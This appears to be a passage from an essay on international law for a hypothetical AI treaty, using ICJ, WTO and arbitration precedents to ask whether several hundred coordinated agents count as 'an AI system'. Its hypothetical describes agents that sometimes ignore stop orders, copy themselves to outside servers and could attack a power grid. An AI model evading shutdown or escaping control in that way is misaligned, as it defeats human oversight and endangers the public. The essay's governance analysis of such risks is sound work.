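| --- | --- |
| Testing the agents as a group at a data centre that inspectors may already enter | Existing authority |
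| Treating agents that share a model and a task as "an AI system" | Probably existing authority, with written reasons |
| Entering a cloud company's site that the treaty does not open to inspectors | Fresh consent |
| Adding the computation used to run the agents to a threshold that counts only training | Fresh consent |

The home state would still object to the second row, but it could see the argument and contest it before the secretariat applied the same interpretation to ten other developers. The secretariat could also begin the group tests at once instead of waiting years for an amendment.

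One weakness of the method is that the states that cause the most concern can refuse the second group of measures. Iran signed an additional protocol in 2003, applied it for two periods without ratifying it, and stopped in 2021. Under an AI treaty, the state that refuses might host the developer that worries the other states.

The other weakness is that the secretariat itself decides which measures its existing authority covers, and it has an interest in finding that it already has the authority it wants. The IAEA took its proposals to a board of member governments, which limited that temptation. An AI treaty could require the same step, and some treaties go further and deny the secretariat particular powers. Drafters would still have to decide how to treat doubtful measures. If each one needed fresh consent, the home state would have a reason to call every measure doubtful, including the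 test of the agents as a group.

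## Rulings and opinions of international courts

If the home state and the secretariat disagree about whether the treaty already covers the agents, the parties could leave the decision to judges. The obvious choice is the International Court of Justice in The Hague, whose 15 judges are elected by the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Either one state can sue another there for a binding judgment, or an authorised body can ask the Court for an advisory opinion. The drafters of an AI treaty would have to prepare for both.

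### Suing for a binding judgment

Only states can sue or be sued at the Court, so the objecting state could sue the home state but not the developer, and the treaty's secretariat couldn't sue anyone. Both states must also have accepted the Court's jurisdiction, meaning its authority to decide the case. Under Article 36 of the Court's Statute, they can do this mainly by submitting a dispute that has already arisen, joining a treaty with a clause that sends disputes to the Court, or filing general declarations that accept its jurisdiction in advance.

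The treaty clause is the only one an AI treaty could rely on, since a home state that expects to lose has no reason to agree to a case once the dispute has begun. The clause would let any party refer a dispute about the treaty's interpretation or application, including whether it covers a particular system. Many such clauses require negotiations first, so this one would need a deadline, or the home state could claim for a year that talks were still going well. The treaty would also have to prohibit reservations to the clause. (A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes part of a treaty for itself when it joins.)

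The objecting state probably wouldn't have to show that the agents had harmed it. In 2022 the International Court of Justice let The Gambia proceed against Myanmar under the Genocide Convention, although the alleged victims were not Gambian. It held that every party to the convention has a legal interest in the others' compliance. The same reasoning should apply to a duty to prevent a global catastrophe.

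A judgment binds only the states in the case, and only for that case. If the Court ruled that the agents were one system, a third state with similar agents could still formally disagree, though it would expect to lose if sued. Other parties to the treaty may intervene when a case depends on what the treaty means, and the Court's interpretation then binds any that do.

If the home state ignored the judgment, the objecting state could take the matter to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with a judgment Nicaragua had won against it.

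### Asking for an advisory opinion

The General Assembly and the Security Council can ask the International Court of Justice about any legal question. According to paragraph 28 of the Court's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), other bodies can ask only if the General Assembly has authorised them to, the question is a legal one, and it falls within the scope of their activities.

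An AI treaty would therefore have to create an organisation, name the organ that may request an opinion and set the majority needed for a request. The General Assembly would then have to authorise that organ to do so. Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention is a possible model. It lets the conference and the executive council each request an opinion, subject to the same authorisation. In a treaty with 60 parties, the home state could block a request alone if the rule were consensus. If the rule were a simple majority of all parties, blocking it would take 30 parties, including the home state, withholding their votes.

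The Court can answer a proper request without any state's consent. In the strike case, one participant argued that the Court would be deciding a dispute between employers and workers without their consent. The judges rejected this argument (paragraphs 34 to 37) and repeated that only "compelling reasons" could lead them to refuse a request.

An advisory opinion does not bind anyone by itself, but states can agree beforehand to obey it. The parties to a 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities accept the Court's opinion on certain disputes as decisive. A similar clause in an AI treaty would give the organisation something close to a binding judgment without one government having to sue another.

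### Where the United States and China stand

Neither country accepts the Court's general jurisdiction. The United States accepted it in 1946 but gave notice in October 1985 that it would withdraw, after the Court had agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for armed rebels. It has also withdrawn from narrower agreements after being sued under them. In 2005 it left the protocol under which Mexico had sued over Mexicans arrested in the United States, and in 2018 it left a similar protocol on diplomatic relations after the Palestinians sued over the move of the American embassy to Jerusalem. It remains a party to other treaties that send disputes to the Court, many of them decades old.

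China's Nationalist government also filed a declaration accepting the Court's general jurisdiction in 1946. The People's Republic told the UN in 1972 that it did not recognise that declaration, and it has never filed one of its own. When it joins a treaty with a clause giving the Court jurisdiction, it usually makes a reservation to that clause.

China's experience in the South China Sea arbitration has probably not encouraged it to let international judges decide what a treaty covers. The Philippines began the case under the UN's law of the sea convention, and China refused to take part. China had earlier filed a declaration excluding several kinds of dispute, including disputes over sea boundaries. The arbitrators decided that most of the Philippine claims fell outside those exclusions, and in 2016 they ruled largely against China, which rejected the award. A Chinese official reading a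 draft AI treaty could reasonably worry that judges would interpret its exclusions just as narrowly.

Both governments are more willing to argue in advisory proceedings, as they did in the climate case. In the strike case, however, the United States asked in March 2024 to take part, filed a written statement and a set of comments, and then withdrew both documents in September 2025 (paragraphs 7 and 17).

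An AI treaty that sent every dispute to the Court for a binding judgment might therefore lose the two countries it most needs. Advisory opinions look more achievable, and those two governments couldn't fully prevent them. Even if the treaty gave no organ the right to request an opinion, the General Assembly could vote to request one, and no state has a veto there. A state outside the two-member council in MIRI's draft could try to get an opinion this way.

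### How a treaty without the word "strike" came to cover strikes

The strike case is a useful precedent for the agent group because it concerned the right to strike, which the treaty does not name. The treaty is Convention No. 87 (1948) of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, where governments make decisions jointly with representatives of employers and workers. The convention covers freedom of association and gives workers' and employers' organisations the right "to organise their administration and activities". According to the Los Angeles Times' *United Nations' top court says right to strike is protected* (2026), 158 countries have ratified it.

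The ILO's Committee of Experts, which now has 20 independent members, reviews how governments apply the conventions. Its interpretation of Convention No. 87 developed gradually over 33 years (paragraph 80). In 1959 it saw "a possibility" that a ban on strikes might conflict with the Convention. By 1973 it regarded a general ban as a considerable restriction on unions' right to organise their activities, and in 1983 it called such a ban incompatible with the principles of freedom of association. In 1992 it concluded that Article 3 of the Convention "includes recourse to strikes".

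A separate ILO committee on freedom of association, with equal numbers of members from governments, employers and workers, developed its position in a similar way. In 1952 it called strikes an essential part of trade union rights, but it did not link the right to strike to Convention No. 87 until 1977 (paragraphs 48 and 81). Five commissions of inquiry also found that the Convention protects strikes.

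Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* describes a consensus that lasted until employers spoke out in 2012, but the Court traces their challenge to 1989 (paragraph 50). The employers objected to both the experts' conclusion and their authority to reach it. They pointed out that Article 37 of the ILO's constitution refers disputes over interpretation to the Court, and argued that the experts could not decide such disputes unless the members amended the constitution (paragraph 52).

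The system broke down at the ILO's annual conference in 2012. A committee of governments, employers and workers normally chooses suspected violations from the experts' report and discusses them. That year the employers refused to discuss any case that concerned Convention No. 87 or referred to a right to strike. The two sides couldn't agree on a list, so the committee examined no cases under any convention (paragraph 51), including those on forced labour and child labour. The committee later resumed its work but excluded the right to strike from its conclusions.

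### The question that the ILO asked

After years of failed talks, the workers' group asked the ILO in July 2023 to refer two questions to the Court. The first was whether Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. The second was whether the Committee of Experts was competent to decide that it does and, if so, to specify the right's limits.

An early draft of the resolution included the second question, but the version that the ILO's Governing Body voted on did not (paragraph 59). On 10 November 2023, the body referred only the first question. The International Organisation of Employers' *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue* nevertheless said the vote was about whether the experts' guidance could be the only legitimate ILO guidance on strikes. That had been the employers' main worry, but the final question did not mention the experts.

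At the hearings in October 2025, the unions' lawyer Harold Koh warned that if the Court found no right to strike in the Convention, employers would attack that right one country at a time. Roberto Suárez Santos, speaking for the employers, replied that national rules on strikes differ too much for the judges to read "an abstract right to strike" into the Convention, as The Standard's *Top UN court to rule on right to strike* reported. Japan, which has ratified the Convention, argued in a written statement published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs that the Convention does not cover strikes, whatever the ILO's supervisory bodies think.

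The Court published its opinion on 21 May 2026. By ten votes to four, the judges found that the Convention protects the right to strike.

### How the Court reached its answer

The judges began with the text. They said that a treaty's silence on a subject does not necessarily exclude that subject, unless the wording, context and purpose point that way (paragraph 68). The ordinary meaning of "activities" generally includes any action taken to pursue an objective. Workers strike to press or resist demands, so a strike can be one of a union's "activities" (paragraph 70). The Convention's purpose is to improve working conditions by guaranteeing freedom of association, and strikes are one of the main tools that unions use for this (paragraphs 72 and 73). By paragraph 74, the judges had provisionally found for the unions without relying on the experts.

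The judges then asked whether the parties' later conduct had established an agreement about the Convention's meaning. The experts' statements could not establish this alone, because the practice has to be the parties' own (paragraph 83). The statements would count here only if they led to, or referred to, state practice that showed agreement. A "significant majority" of the parties had accepted the experts' reading, but several had openly challenged it, some of them during the case itself (paragraph 85). Such conflicting positions rule out a finding of agreement (paragraph 86), so the judges concluded that later practice had not settled the question (paragraph 87).

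Japan and the other opponents objected, and so avoided a finding that their own practice showed agreement. Their objections did not change the result, because the judges had already found that strikes fall within the ordinary meaning of "activities".

The judges later used the majority's practice as a supplementary means of interpretation, to confirm what they had already concluded (paragraphs 112 to 115). They treated the experts' views in the same way. In paragraph 118 they said they could give "great weight" to the ILO's supervisory bodies but were "in no way obliged" to follow them.

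The most debatable step comes between these two. The judges looked at two UN human rights treaties from 1966. One expressly protects the right to strike, and the other protects freedom of association. Most, but not all, parties to Convention No. 87 have joined both. In paragraph 90 the judges said that a rule from another treaty can count even if it does not bind every party, provided it expresses the parties' common understanding.

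Four parties to Convention No. 87 had joined neither of the 1966 treaties. For three, the judges relied on what their governments had told ILO bodies about strikes. For the fourth, Saint Lucia, they saw no sign that it had ever objected (paragraph 94). They also noted that none of the states that opposed the unions in the case (Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland) had entirely excluded the right to strike from its obligations under the 1966 treaty that protects that right. The judges concluded that the two treaties help establish "a common understanding" that freedom of association under Convention No. 87 includes strikes (paragraph 96).

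This is hard to reconcile with the finding, nine paragraphs earlier, that opposition had prevented agreement. A government can accept a right to strike under one treaty and still deny that an older treaty contains it, which was roughly Japan's position. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, accepts the Court's answer but questions how it handled interpretation and state consent.

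The step also matters for the agent group. If 52 of the invented treaty's 60 parties later joined a second AI agreement that defined "AI system" to include linked agents, and the other eight said nothing, then under the Court's approach that definition could affect the first treaty, even though it would not bind all of that treaty's parties. A home state that wanted to keep the narrow meaning should object when it signs the second agreement as well as at meetings under the first.

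The home state's objections would still give it only limited protection, because "an AI system" is a broad phrase, much like "activities". Judges could decide that the phrase includes several hundred agents working together and then cite the other parties' practice as confirmation. The home state would have a stronger case if the treaty listed the covered systems exhaustively and left out groups, because the state challenging it would then depend much more on later practice.

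### What the dissenters said

Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Hmoud voted against the answer. According to UN News (2026), Tomka argued that Convention No. 87 protects the formation, autonomy and internal administration of unions but not particular forms of economic action such as strikes. Xue called the opinion an "exercise of human rights advocacy" and thought the judges should have kept to the text and the drafting history.

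The drafting history was the employers' best evidence. In 1948 the ILO's staff reported that several governments had said the planned treaty concerned freedom of association, not strikes. The staff agreed and left strikes out of the draft (paragraph 108). The majority replied that the governments had been answering a question about public officials, so their intention about strikes in general remained unclear (paragraphs 110 and 111). Julia Emtseva's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) explains that Tomka thought the record left "little doubt" that the drafters never meant to include the right to strike.

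Tomka has a point, because although the questionnaire concerned public officials, the staff's conclusion was broader and a few governments had also answered in general terms. But governments ratify the text, not the staff's notes, and the text does not exclude strikes. Negotiators who want to keep something out of an AI treaty should therefore write the exclusion into it. If they only agree during the talks to leave agent groups for later, judges may find the record inconclusive.

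Some judges in the majority also had doubts about the reasoning. Dalveer Bhandari would have given the ILO bodies' statements "due weight", depending on the expertise and consensus behind each one. He thought "great weight" suited human rights committees that work more like courts. Dire Tladi feared it was premature to assign such statements to a fixed legal category. Vice-President Julia Sebutinde found the text so clear that she saw no need for the supplementary material.

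### What the opinion left undecided

The Court refused to bring back the question about the experts' competence because the Governing Body had deliberately dropped it (paragraph 59). It therefore did not decide whether the experts may interpret ILO conventions with authority. Tomka thought the majority had answered the question anyway by giving the experts' views "great weight". That overstates the legal effect of the opinion, which does not oblige a government to obey the experts. But the phrase will help them in practice, and *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice* (Bogg, 2026) expects it to strengthen the influence of the ILO's committees in other courts.

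The judges also declined to define the right's content, scope or conditions (paragraph 140), so the opinion does not settle whether nurses may strike or how much notice a union must give. CEBRI, a Brazilian think tank, notes that these matters can still be addressed through national regulation, by the ILO's supervisory bodies or at the annual labour conference. Emtseva thinks this lets employers keep arguing their case, because they had always objected partly to who defines the right. The outlook in the Leiden post is more hopeful, because the committee on freedom of association had settled many of the details before 2012 with the employers' support.

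The Governing Body was due to consider the opinion at its November 2026 session. It met that month and re-elected the ILO's Director-General, Gilbert Houngbo. Neither The Rio Times' *UN Labour Body Re-Elects Togo's Houngbo* (2026) nor The Straits Times' *UN labour agency chief Houngbo wins second term, AI and funding in focus* mentions a decision on the strike opinion, so it isn't clear whether the employers have accepted it. Wolters Kluwer's commentary *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), written in July, called the opinion a turning point but probably not the end of the dispute.

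### How the United States stopped the WTO's Appellate Body

The losing side in the strike case has kept working within the ILO, but the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body fared much worse when a powerful member decided that the body had exceeded its mandate.

From 1995, WTO members accepted compulsory rulings on trade disputes, and both the United States and China (after it joined in 2001) regularly took part in cases. A losing government couldn't veto a ruling, which took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. Appeals went to the Appellate Body, which had seven members, three of whom heard each appeal. Appointing a member required consensus, so any one government could block it. The United States opposed the reappointment of one member in 2016 and blocked all appointments from 2017. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended,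 leaving too few to hear new appeals.

American officials under several presidents had accused the WTO's Appellate Body of adding to member countries' obligations, which the WTO's rules forbid. They also complained that it treated its earlier rulings as precedents, missed its 90-day deadline and let its own members finish cases after their terms had expired.

The longest dispute was over "zeroing", a way of calculating duties on goods that a foreign company sells too cheaply. Suppose a product costs $100 in its home market, and the company exports one unit at $90 and another at $110. The average export price equals the home price. An authority that uses zeroing counts the first sale as $10 too cheap but counts the extra $10 on the second as zero instead of letting it offset the first, so it finds unfair pricing and can impose a duty.

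The WTO's agreement on anti-dumping duties does not mention zeroing. The United States argued that it had therefore kept the right to use the method, and pointed to a clause that requires adjudicators to accept any permissible interpretation by a national authority. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against it, mainly because the agreement requires a fair comparison and an authority must assess the product as a whole. American officials saw this as a new obligation that their negotiators had never accepted.

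The Appellate Body's defenders replied that it had only done its job. Governments had left the text vague, then brought cases that the adjudicators could not refuse to decide. They also argued that following earlier rulings made trade law more predictable, an aim stated in the WTO's rules, and that members who thought a ruling was wrong could have used their power to adopt a different interpretation.

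The defence is convincing on whether the body should have ruled, but less convincing on whether members could correct its rulings, because a government with an unpopular view had no realistic chance of winning the required three-fourths of members. The complaint about deadlines was also true, although the blocked appointments made the delays worse. Other members proposed procedural changes in 2019, but the United States found them insufficient.

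After that, a losing government could keep the first ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that had no one to hear the appeal. Some members, including the EU and China, set up a substitute system among themselves, but the United States did not join.

The drafters of an AI treaty could prevent a single government from blocking appointments to a new tribunal by having its judges elected by majority vote or letting them stay in office until successors take over. The International Court of Justice is less exposed to this problem because the Security Council's veto does not apply to the election of its judges. But a government that can't block appointments can still leave the treaty, and if the treaty covers catastrophic risk, its withdrawal could do more harm than a blocked court.

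### What judges could do with the agent group

The judges' main advantage is that they would have less to gain from the answer than almost anyone else involved. Many governments rely on the home state for computing power, and the secretariat may want a larger role. The Court has 15 judges from different countries, and neither the home state nor the objecting state can dismiss them. A judge may share a nationality with one side but would have only one vote among many.

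The Court would also have to give reasons. When a conference of the parties votes 45 to 15, a developer learns only that its agents are covered. If the judges explained that the agents form one system because they share a model and pursue a common task, a second developer whose agents only trade with each other could see that its case was different. A home state that lost could also use the dissents to propose better wording.

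The strike opinion took thirty months from the request, and the developer may have retired the agents before the judges reply. In a lawsuit, the Court can order a state to take binding interim measures within weeks, but it has no equivalent power when asked for an advisory opinion. An opinion on what "an AI system" means would still be useful for later groups of agents, but it would come too late to deal with an immediate danger from this one.

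**Secrecy.** The best evidence would be the developer's logs and test results, which may contain trade secrets or instructions for a cyberattack. The Court normally publishes written arguments once the hearings begin, as it did in the strike case (paragraph 22), and in a lawsuit each side expects to see the other's evidence. The developer's home state could refuse to hand over the logs. In the Court's first case, in 1949, it asked Britain for naval orders and Britain refused, citing secrecy, but the judges drew no conclusion against Britain. An AI treaty could provide for closed hearings and let the judges presume that withheld test results were unfavourable.

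Few international judges would have the technical knowledge to tell from a log whether two AI agents are coordinating or only using the same database. The International Court of Justice can appoint its own experts, as it did in the Corfu Channel case in 1949, when naval officers advised it on whether Albania could have seen mines being laid in its waters. It can also hear scientists called by one party and let the other party question them, as it did in the Whaling case. These methods help judges weigh test results, but the Court would still need someone else to run the tests.

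It would make sense for the scientific panel to test the group of agents first and for the judges then to decide what the treaty's words mean. The request could state the panel's findings and ask, "Does 'an AI system' include agents that run on one model, exchange messages and divide a common task?" The judges could answer that without choosing between rival test results. "Is an evasion rate of 1 in 20 a serious risk?" would be harder, because they would have to decide how much danger to tolerate. They might well decline to give a number, as they declined to define the limits of the right to strike.

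Whoever drafts the request can therefore decide much of what the Court settles. The home state might agree to a question about its agents if the request left out who may classify the next system. If the parties agreed to that limit, the Court would probably respect it, as it did when the ILO dropped the question about its experts.

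## Terms whose meaning changes with technology

If the parties ask judges whether "an AI system" includes the agents, the judges must first decide which year's meaning to use. The phrase may have had a narrower meaning when the states signed the treaty than when the developer ran several hundred copies of its model. Evolutionary interpretation uses the later meaning. In 2009, in a dispute over river navigation rights, the International Court of Justice set out its main test for when to use the later meaning.

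### How "commerce" came to include tourists

An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua the San Juan River, which runs along part of its border with Costa Rica. It also gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of the river "con objetos de comercio". When the two governments disagreed about whether Costa Rican boats could carry tourists, the International Court of Justice had to interpret both "objetos" and "comercio" (*Navigational and Related Rights*, 2009).

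Nicaragua translated "objetos" as "articles", which would have limited the right to carrying goods for sale, while Costa Rica translated it as "purposes". The judges agreed with Costa Rica, mainly because the rest of the sentence made no sense under Nicaragua's translation. They also noted that an unratified treaty from a few months earlier had used "artículos de comercio", which plainly meant goods, and that the negotiators had then replaced the phrase.

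The remaining term was "comercio". Nicaragua argued that in 1858 the word meant trade in goods. There were no tourists yet, and although carrying passengers on the river was already profitable, Nicaragua said that nobody called this commerce.

The judges held that the present meaning of "comercio" applied, so they didn't decide whether Nicaragua was right about its meaning in 1858. Under their test, judges presume as a general rule that the parties intended a term's meaning to evolve if two conditions hold. The parties must have used a generic term whose meaning they must have known was likely to change, and the treaty must be meant to last for a very long time or be "of continuing duration". "Comercio" refers to a class of activity and the treaty had no end date, so the right extended to carrying passengers for profit, including tourists.

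The judges also rejected Costa Rica's broadest claim, that "comercio" included any dealings between people. Costa Rica had cited nineteenth-century dictionaries for this meaning, but it would have covered almost every boat on the river and left the words "for the purposes of commerce" with virtually no effect. The clause therefore did not cover police boats or boats that carried passengers for free or for a token price.

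Nicaragua also argued that judges should read the right narrowly because it limited Nicaragua's sovereignty, and the home state of an AI developer would probably argue the same. The Court replied that a clause limiting sovereignty should be interpreted like any other.

### Where the presumption came from

The International Court of Justice had applied this idea before the river case, in a 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. The League of Nations had put South Africa in charge of the territory, a former German colony, after the First World War. The League's founding treaty described the well-being and development of the people in such territories as a "sacred trust". The Court called concepts like this "by definition evolutionary" and said that the treaty's parties must have accepted them as such. It concluded that the trust's ultimate objective was self-determination and independence, which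 few colonial governments would have agreed to in 1919. But words such as "development" already refer to change, so the opinion didn't establish how to interpret an ordinary noun.

The Aegean Sea judgment of 1978 extended the idea to legal terms in general use. Greece had sued Turkey over the continental shelf, the seabed off a coast where a state has rights to oil and minerals. Greece relied on a 1928 treaty for settling disputes, but when it joined, it had excluded disputes about its own "territorial status". It argued that the exclusion couldn't cover the shelf, since states had no shelf rights at the time. The judges held that "territorial status" was a generic term whose meaning followed the law as it developed. The exclusion therefore covered the shelf, so Greece couldn't rely on the treaty and lost its case.

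A term whose meaning changes with technology can narrow a treaty's effect if it appears in an exemption. If an AI treaty exempted "defensive military systems", a state could argue that the term had come to include groups of AI agents that attack an enemy's networks before the enemy strikes.

Judges don't treat every term this way. The International Law Commission notes that the decisions favouring the original meaning mostly concern specific terms, such as a watershed, the mouth of a river or the centre of its main channel. Terms like these define borders, which would be of little use if they moved whenever geographers changed how they used the words.

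The Commission has avoided choosing between the two approaches. In 1966 it left the question of time out of its draft rules because a comprehensive rule would have been too difficult to write. Conclusion 8 of its 2018 conclusions, as annexed by the UN General Assembly, addresses only the evidence, providing that later agreements and practice "may assist in determining whether or not" the parties presumably intended a term to evolve. The commentary adds that interpreters should be somewhat cautious about adopting an evolving meaning in a particular case.

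National courts have used such evidence both to broaden treaty terms and to refuse to broaden them. New Zealand's Court of Appeal read "custody rights" in a 1980 treaty on child abduction to include the rights of people who care for a child without a formal legal right to custody, because laws and court decisions in several countries had moved in that direction. The US Supreme Court refused to extend "bodily injury" in a 1929 air travel treaty to purely mental injury, because most parties had continued to understand the term as physical.

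### Old treaties and new equipment

The dispute over the Iron Rhine railway is closer to the AI problem than the river case, which was more about a new kind of customer than a new technology. An 1839 treaty let Belgium extend a road or canal across Dutch territory to Germany at its own expense, and the two countries later agreed on a railway instead. The line fell out of regular use in 1991. Belgium then asked to reopen it for 43 trains a day, each 700 metres long and able to travel at 100 kilometres an hour.

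The Netherlands said this was effectively a new railway, so Belgium had to pay for it. Belgium said it was only an existing line in need of maintenance, so the Netherlands had to pay. Arbitrators working under the Permanent Court of Arbitration decided the case in 2005. They accepted that no one in 1839 could have foreseen electrification or its cost, and said the dispute involved new technical developments rather than a generic term. They still preferred an evolving interpretation because it would keep the treaty effective.

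Neither government got everything it wanted. Belgium's right of transit applied to the modernised line, but so did the conditions attached to that right. The Netherlands had to restore the track to its 1991 condition, and the treaty's rules on cost continued to govern the upgrade. If an objecting state used this award to extend an AI treaty to new equipment, it would have to accept that any protections for developers also applied to that equipment.

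The arbitrators cited a Dutch court's decision on an 1884 convention that protected undersea telegraph cables. The court thought it reasonable to protect telephone cables too, although they had not existed in 1884. But a telephone cable does much the same job in the same place as a telegraph cable, and the Iron Rhine was still a railway on the same route, so neither decision shows that a treaty can extend to something with a different function.

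When China joined the WTO in 2001, it promised to open "sound recording distribution services" to foreign companies. In a later WTO case, the United States said that this included music sent over the internet, while China said that it meant only recordings on physical media such as CDs. *Technological Change and the Timing of GATS Schedules* (2009) reported these positions while the case was under way.

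The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against China in December 2009. It found that "sound recording" and "distribution" were generic enough that what they covered could change over time, and that WTO members had accepted these obligations for an indefinite period. It also gave the practical reason that identical words could mean different things for different members if each country's commitments kept the meaning they had on the day it joined. If an AI treaty were read that way, and one state joined in 2028 and another in 2035, "AI system" could cover groups of AI agents in one country but not in the other.

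The ruling is weaker evidence about technology that nobody foresaw. Companies were already selling music online when China joined, so China could have written "on physical media" into its promise.

### Gene editing and an exemption that did not grow

The EU's experience with gene editing shows that whether a law covers a new technology can depend on which of the law's terms changes in meaning. A 2001 directive requires safety checks and authorisation before anyone releases a genetically modified organism. It exempts organisms made by mutagenesis, which at the time mostly meant using radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. Newer tools, such as CRISPR, can make a mutation at a chosen place in the genome without adding foreign DNA.

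A French farmers' union and other groups argued that the exemption should not cover the newer methods. Michal Bobek, the EU Court of Justice's adviser in the case, thought that "mutagenesis" should include new techniques as they appeared. That reading would have exempted gene-edited crops from most of the directive. The Court disagreed in July 2018, citing a recital, or introductory explanation, that describes the exempt methods as conventional and having a long safety record. The newer methods had no such record, so the directive's controls applied to them.

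The Court therefore limited the directive's exemption to older methods, which left new technology covered by the directive. Because the ruling concerns EU legislation, it doesn't follow the Costa Rica test, but a similar clause in an AI treaty could work the same way.

The ruling suited people who wanted caution, but many plant scientists objected that it regulated the method rather than the plant. A wheat plant with a certain mutation was exempt if a breeder had produced it using radiation, but needed authorisation if a laboratory had made the identical mutation with CRISPR.

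EU legislators took nearly eight years to change the result. The European Commission proposed new rules in 2023, and Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in December 2025, according to EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026). Parliament approved the Council's text without amendments on 17 June 2026 (Council of the European Union, 2026), and the text became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026).

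The regulation treats a gene-edited plant much like a conventional crop if its genetic changes could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding, according to *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (Lithuania's Ministry of Environment, 2026). Other gene-edited plants face stricter rules. The regulation applies two years after it enters into force, according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*, so the 2018 ruling will have shaped the law for about ten years. The EU could replace the law without every government's agreement, but the parties to an AI treaty would find it harder to correct a ruling they disliked, since any state could decline the amendment.

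### A ban defined by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 avoids much of this difficulty. Its ban on agents with no peaceful justification applies "whatever their origin or method of production". The drafters couldn't have listed the agents that genetic engineering would make possible, because scientists first combined DNA from different organisms and copied it in bacteria at about the time of the treaty. But the ban still covers an engineered virus with no peaceful use, even if every word keeps its 1972 meaning.

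The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have repeatedly confirmed at their review conferences that its ban covers new technology. In 1980 they declared the ban comprehensive enough to cover recent scientific developments. In 1996 they mentioned genetic engineering and applications of genome studies, and in 2006 they stated that the ban included artificially created agents and their components. These declarations made it harder for a government to claim later that a new technique was outside the treaty. But each one needed consensus, and in 2022 the parties couldn't agree on a declaration that reviewed the treaty article by article.

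The ban's broad wording did not make it effective by itself. After joining, the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering to develop more dangerous strains. The scope of the ban was clear enough, but no inspectors had the power to find the laboratories. Defining a ban by purpose also shifts disputes to what the purpose is, since a government can say that it keeps a dangerous pathogen to develop a vaccine. An AI developer could likewise say that its agents copy themselves to outside servers only as part of a security test.

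### Which AI terms can evolve

The hypothetical AI treaty covers "any AI system that poses a serious risk of catastrophic harm through loss of human control". If the treaty has no end date, it meets the condition on duration, so the main issue is whether each term is generic.

The meaning of "AI system" can almost certainly change with technology, because the term names a class of technology that everyone expects to change, much as "comercio" named a class of activity. A system based on something other than neural networks could therefore fall under the treaty without an amendment. It is less certain whether several hundred agents count as one system, because that depends on how to count members of the class. The objecting state would need evidence that the usual way of counting had changed. It could point to companies that sell groups of agents as single products, or to regulators that test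 and license them as a unit.

"Catastrophic harm" can come to include new kinds of harm. Negotiators might have been thinking of mass deaths, but the failure of every payment system on a continent could later qualify. The required severity is harder to lower, because the word "catastrophic" would have almost no effect if any serious accident counted. The judges in the river case rejected Costa Rica's broad reading of "comercio" for a similar reason.

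The meaning of "loss of human control" could broaden or narrow. When the treaty is signed, people might say that they control an agent if they can stop it within seconds. Ten years later, companies might routinely let agents work for weeks and call them controlled if an employee reads a monthly summary. The home state could then argue that a group of agents that sometimes ignored stop orders was under control by the standards of the time. Judges would probably reject this argument because it would defeat the treaty's purpose, but the phrase alone doesn't rule it out.

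A numerical threshold is hard to reinterpret as technology changes. Suppose the annex sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. As training becomes more efficient, increasingly capable models will fall below that figure, as they would with the limits in MIRI's draft. The objecting state could cite the Iron Rhine award and argue that the threshold must fall for the treaty to remain effective. But the arbitrators in that case applied existing words to better equipment and didn't replace a number. If negotiators choose a fixed figure knowing that efficiency will improve, they have chosen certainty over flexibility.

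The meaning of "training" may change even if an agreement's compute threshold does not. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP adjusting a model's parameters and another 4 × 10^24 running older models to write its training data. If "training" comes to include producing the data, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. Running finished agents would not count unless their output was used as training data.

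### The agent group on each reading

Suppose that when the states signed the treaty, engineers used "AI system" to mean one model behind one interface. If the judges keep that meaning, they must consider each agent separately. The home state would then probably win, because a single agent rarely evaded a stop order and may be unable to do much harm alone.

If the judges use the present meaning, and engineers now treat coordinated groups as single systems, the group is "an AI system". The objecting state must still prove a serious risk of catastrophe. The group's higher evasion rate would support its case, but wouldn't be enough if the worst the agents can do is delete some files. If they can also copy themselves to outside servers and attack a power grid, the treaty should cover them. The annex doesn't create a presumption of coverage under either meaning, because the model's training stayed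 below the threshold.

The date of signature matters because groups of several hundred agents already existed in 2026. If negotiators finished the treaty later, such a group would not be an unforeseen technology, and the treaty's original meaning might already include it. The home state would have to argue that the negotiators knew about such groups and chose not to mention them. The Court's opinion on the right to strike suggests that silence alone would not be enough.

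### Whether a generic term amounts to consent

Critics object that judges can use the presumption to supply consent that states never gave. Nobody produced evidence that the negotiators of 1858 had considered whether "comercio" might one day include tourists, and the Court inferred their intention from a common noun and the treaty's duration. According to the International Law Commission, Judge Leonid Skotnikov reached the same result but disagreed with that reasoning. He relied on the parties' own conduct, since Nicaragua had allowed tourist boats for at least a decade without protest.

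In 1997, as a judge in a dispute over dams on the Danube, the Algerian jurist Mohammed Bedjaoui accepted that a treaty's meaning can evolve but warned against confusing interpretation with revision. He also distinguished the definition of a concept from the law that applies to it. Under this approach, judges might decide that "AI system" includes a group of agents, but they could not use the term to create a new duty to license every agent.

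Supporters reply that choosing a generic term is a form of consent, since states that want a fixed meaning can use a list, a date or a narrower word. The Court presented its approach as a way to respect the parties' original intention. Judges already used the rule often in human rights law, and the legal scholar Eirik Bjorge, in *Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2011), thought it significant that the Court had made it clear outside that field. The German jurist Rudolf Bernhardt, whom the Iron Rhine arbitrators quoted, argued that ignoring new developments is hardly compatible with a treaty meant to create lasting relations.

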